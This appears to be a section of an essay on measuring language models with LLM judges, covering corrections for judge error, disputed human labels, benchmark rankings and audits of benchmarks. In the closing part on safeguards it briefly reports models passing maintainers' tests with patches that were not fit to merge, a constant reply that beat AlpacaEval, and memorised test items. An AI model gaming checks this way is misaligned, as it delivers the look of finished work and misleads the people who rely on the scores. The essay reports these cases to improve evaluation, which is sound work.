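In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use human labels to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. They then search for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together best explain all the labels, keeping the last two within their ranges. This stops the estimate from reaching absurd values when labels are scarce.

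They tested the method on toxic-comment classification and on unsafe answers from a language model. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with leading alternatives, including PPI++. A version that estimated the rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Because these are squared errors, the typical error shrank by at most about 5% and 16%. If the ranges are wrong, they bias the estimate, and adding labels doesn't remove that bias, so the method is most useful when there are few labels.

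Their analysis also shows that when failures are rare, it is more important to measure the false-positive rate accurately than sensitivity. At a failure rate of 5%, an error in the false-positive rate matters 19 times as much as an error of the same size in sensitivity.

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to choose which items people read. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) did this to estimate how closely a judge's scores correlate with people's. It used other language models to score every item, then measured the judge's agreement with those models on the full set and on 20 random subsets. People labelled only the subset in which that agreement was closest to its value for the full set.

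Across five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and people needed to label 32.5% fewer items to reach the same accuracy. But it beat random choice in only 53.8% of trials, and in about half of the trials with 50 labels, the largest number tested. It probably helps mainly by avoiding unusually unrepresentative subsets. An evaluator who can collect several hundred labels has less reason to use it.

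### When people disagree

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Small errors in the labels can badly distort the results when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are violations, and people find them all but also mislabel 2% of the compliant replies. They will report about 40 violations. A perfect scorer will flag only the 20 real ones, so its sensitivity will appear to be about 50%.

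Such errors are common even in famous datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) examined ten standard test sets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* had people relabel nine highly cited evaluation datasets. For three of them, the majority vote had zero reliability because the raters disagreed too much for voting to help.

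Adding more raters won't always resolve disagreement. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank objects to treating disagreement as noise, which assumes there is one true label. Two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both have understood it. People's criteria can also change as they read. The hamel.dev guide calls this "criteria drift" and advises reviewing some examples before writing a detailed rubric.

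*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much a judge's measured agreement with humans can depend on the choice of raters. The study used 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The largest judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. A judge 64 times smaller had a much lower correlation with the experts, 0.13, and about the same correlation with the crowdworkers.

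Both panels passed the standard check for rater consistency. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowd was not rating at random. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan found the difference between the panels by checking what their ratings varied with. Which system had written the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings varied with the article instead, so they were no use for ranking the systems.

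This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They also worked under different conditions, because they had a second round in which they saw one another's scores. The study covers only one dataset and one family of judges, but it is enough to show that a claim of "agreement with humans" is uninformative on its own. An evaluator should say who the raters were and choose raters suited to the quality being measured. For medical advice, that may mean doctors for accuracy and patients for clarity.

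### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers advanced the field by competing on them, even though this broke the statistical rule that test data should stay locked away. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that this worked because the ranking of models often stays the same across datasets, even though their accuracy does not carry over even to a similar dataset.

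The best evidence that model rankings carry over from one benchmark to another comes from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but used noisy web data that differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. By this reasoning, a benchmark can support the claim that model A beats model B, but the claim that model A is right 90% of the time holds only for that benchmark.

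Hardt thinks language models have weakened this defence. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it saw more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data just before testing. When a ranking combines many tasks, adding weak models can also change which model leads. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats B on the first two and loses the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, which drops A to fourth. A's average is now 2, so B takes the lead with the same 1.67 as before.

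Other evidence also supports caution about rankings. UMBRELA and human assessors agreed well overall but disagreed about many of the top search systems. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* found that the order of eight public submissions depended strongly on the scoring rule. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* found that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%.

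A hospital can use a ranking to choose between two chatbots, but to decide whether to deploy a chatbot at all, it needs to know how often that chatbot gives dangerous advice. Measuring that absolute rate requires human labels. According to Hardt, an LLM judge can replace only a limited number of them. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), published with Hardt's new book on benchmarking, reports that he sees benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

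### Safeguards and their gaps

A second scorer catches mistakes that only the first makes. If each misses 20% of violations independently, both miss only 4%, but if they miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. In Fiedler's biology test, two judges from different companies picked the same wrong model. A different kind of check, such as human review, is more likely to help. METR found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of coding tasks in one set, but when people reviewed some of its patches, none of those was ready to merge.

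Evaluators can also pair a score with a second measure that should get worse if someone games the score. The shop from the first section could report how many customers with "resolved" conversations write again within a week. That count would include customers who gave up in frustration and then tried again. The pairing works only for side effects that someone anticipated, and neither measure would reveal customers who gave up and never returned.

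Hidden or regularly replaced test items make memorisation harder. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two well-known coding benchmarks, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Some of that gap may arise because familiar problems are also easier. Hiding the items does not correct a scorer's own biases, and the constant reply that beat AlpacaEval did not depend on knowing the questions. Hiding them also prevents outsiders from checking the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that private evaluations rely on the continued goodwill of their owners. One compromise is to publish the design and the scoring rules but keep the items secret. When items are replaced, the new set may be easier or harder, and some old items have to stay if scores are to remain comparable.

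Reading transcripts is the best way to find problems that nobody thought to measure. The hamel.dev guide recommends that a person annotate at least 30 records of real use before asking an AI agent for suggestions, because early suggestions can bias the reader. It then advises reading about 100 records, or continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. The reader can still miss rare problems. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100.

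Automated audits can search far more material than people can. The filter OpenAI used on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, read models' attempts and the records of their failures. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that inspects tasks one by one for faults, such as hidden dependencies on the test environment, that they say human annotators cannot reliably catch. An auditing agent is itself an automated scorer, so people have to check a sample of the tasks it passes as well as those it flags.

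Ganhotra proposes publishing the results of such checks with the score, in an audit trail. It would list what reviewers examined and removed, the unstated requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it would also give a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted. For LLM judges, Fiedler similarly proposes that reports say whether the scores are raw or corrected, give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and say whether the evaluator measured these separately for each model.

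An audit trail shows which checks were done, but not which faults they missed. SWE-bench Verified had a public account of its review, yet many flawed problems got through.
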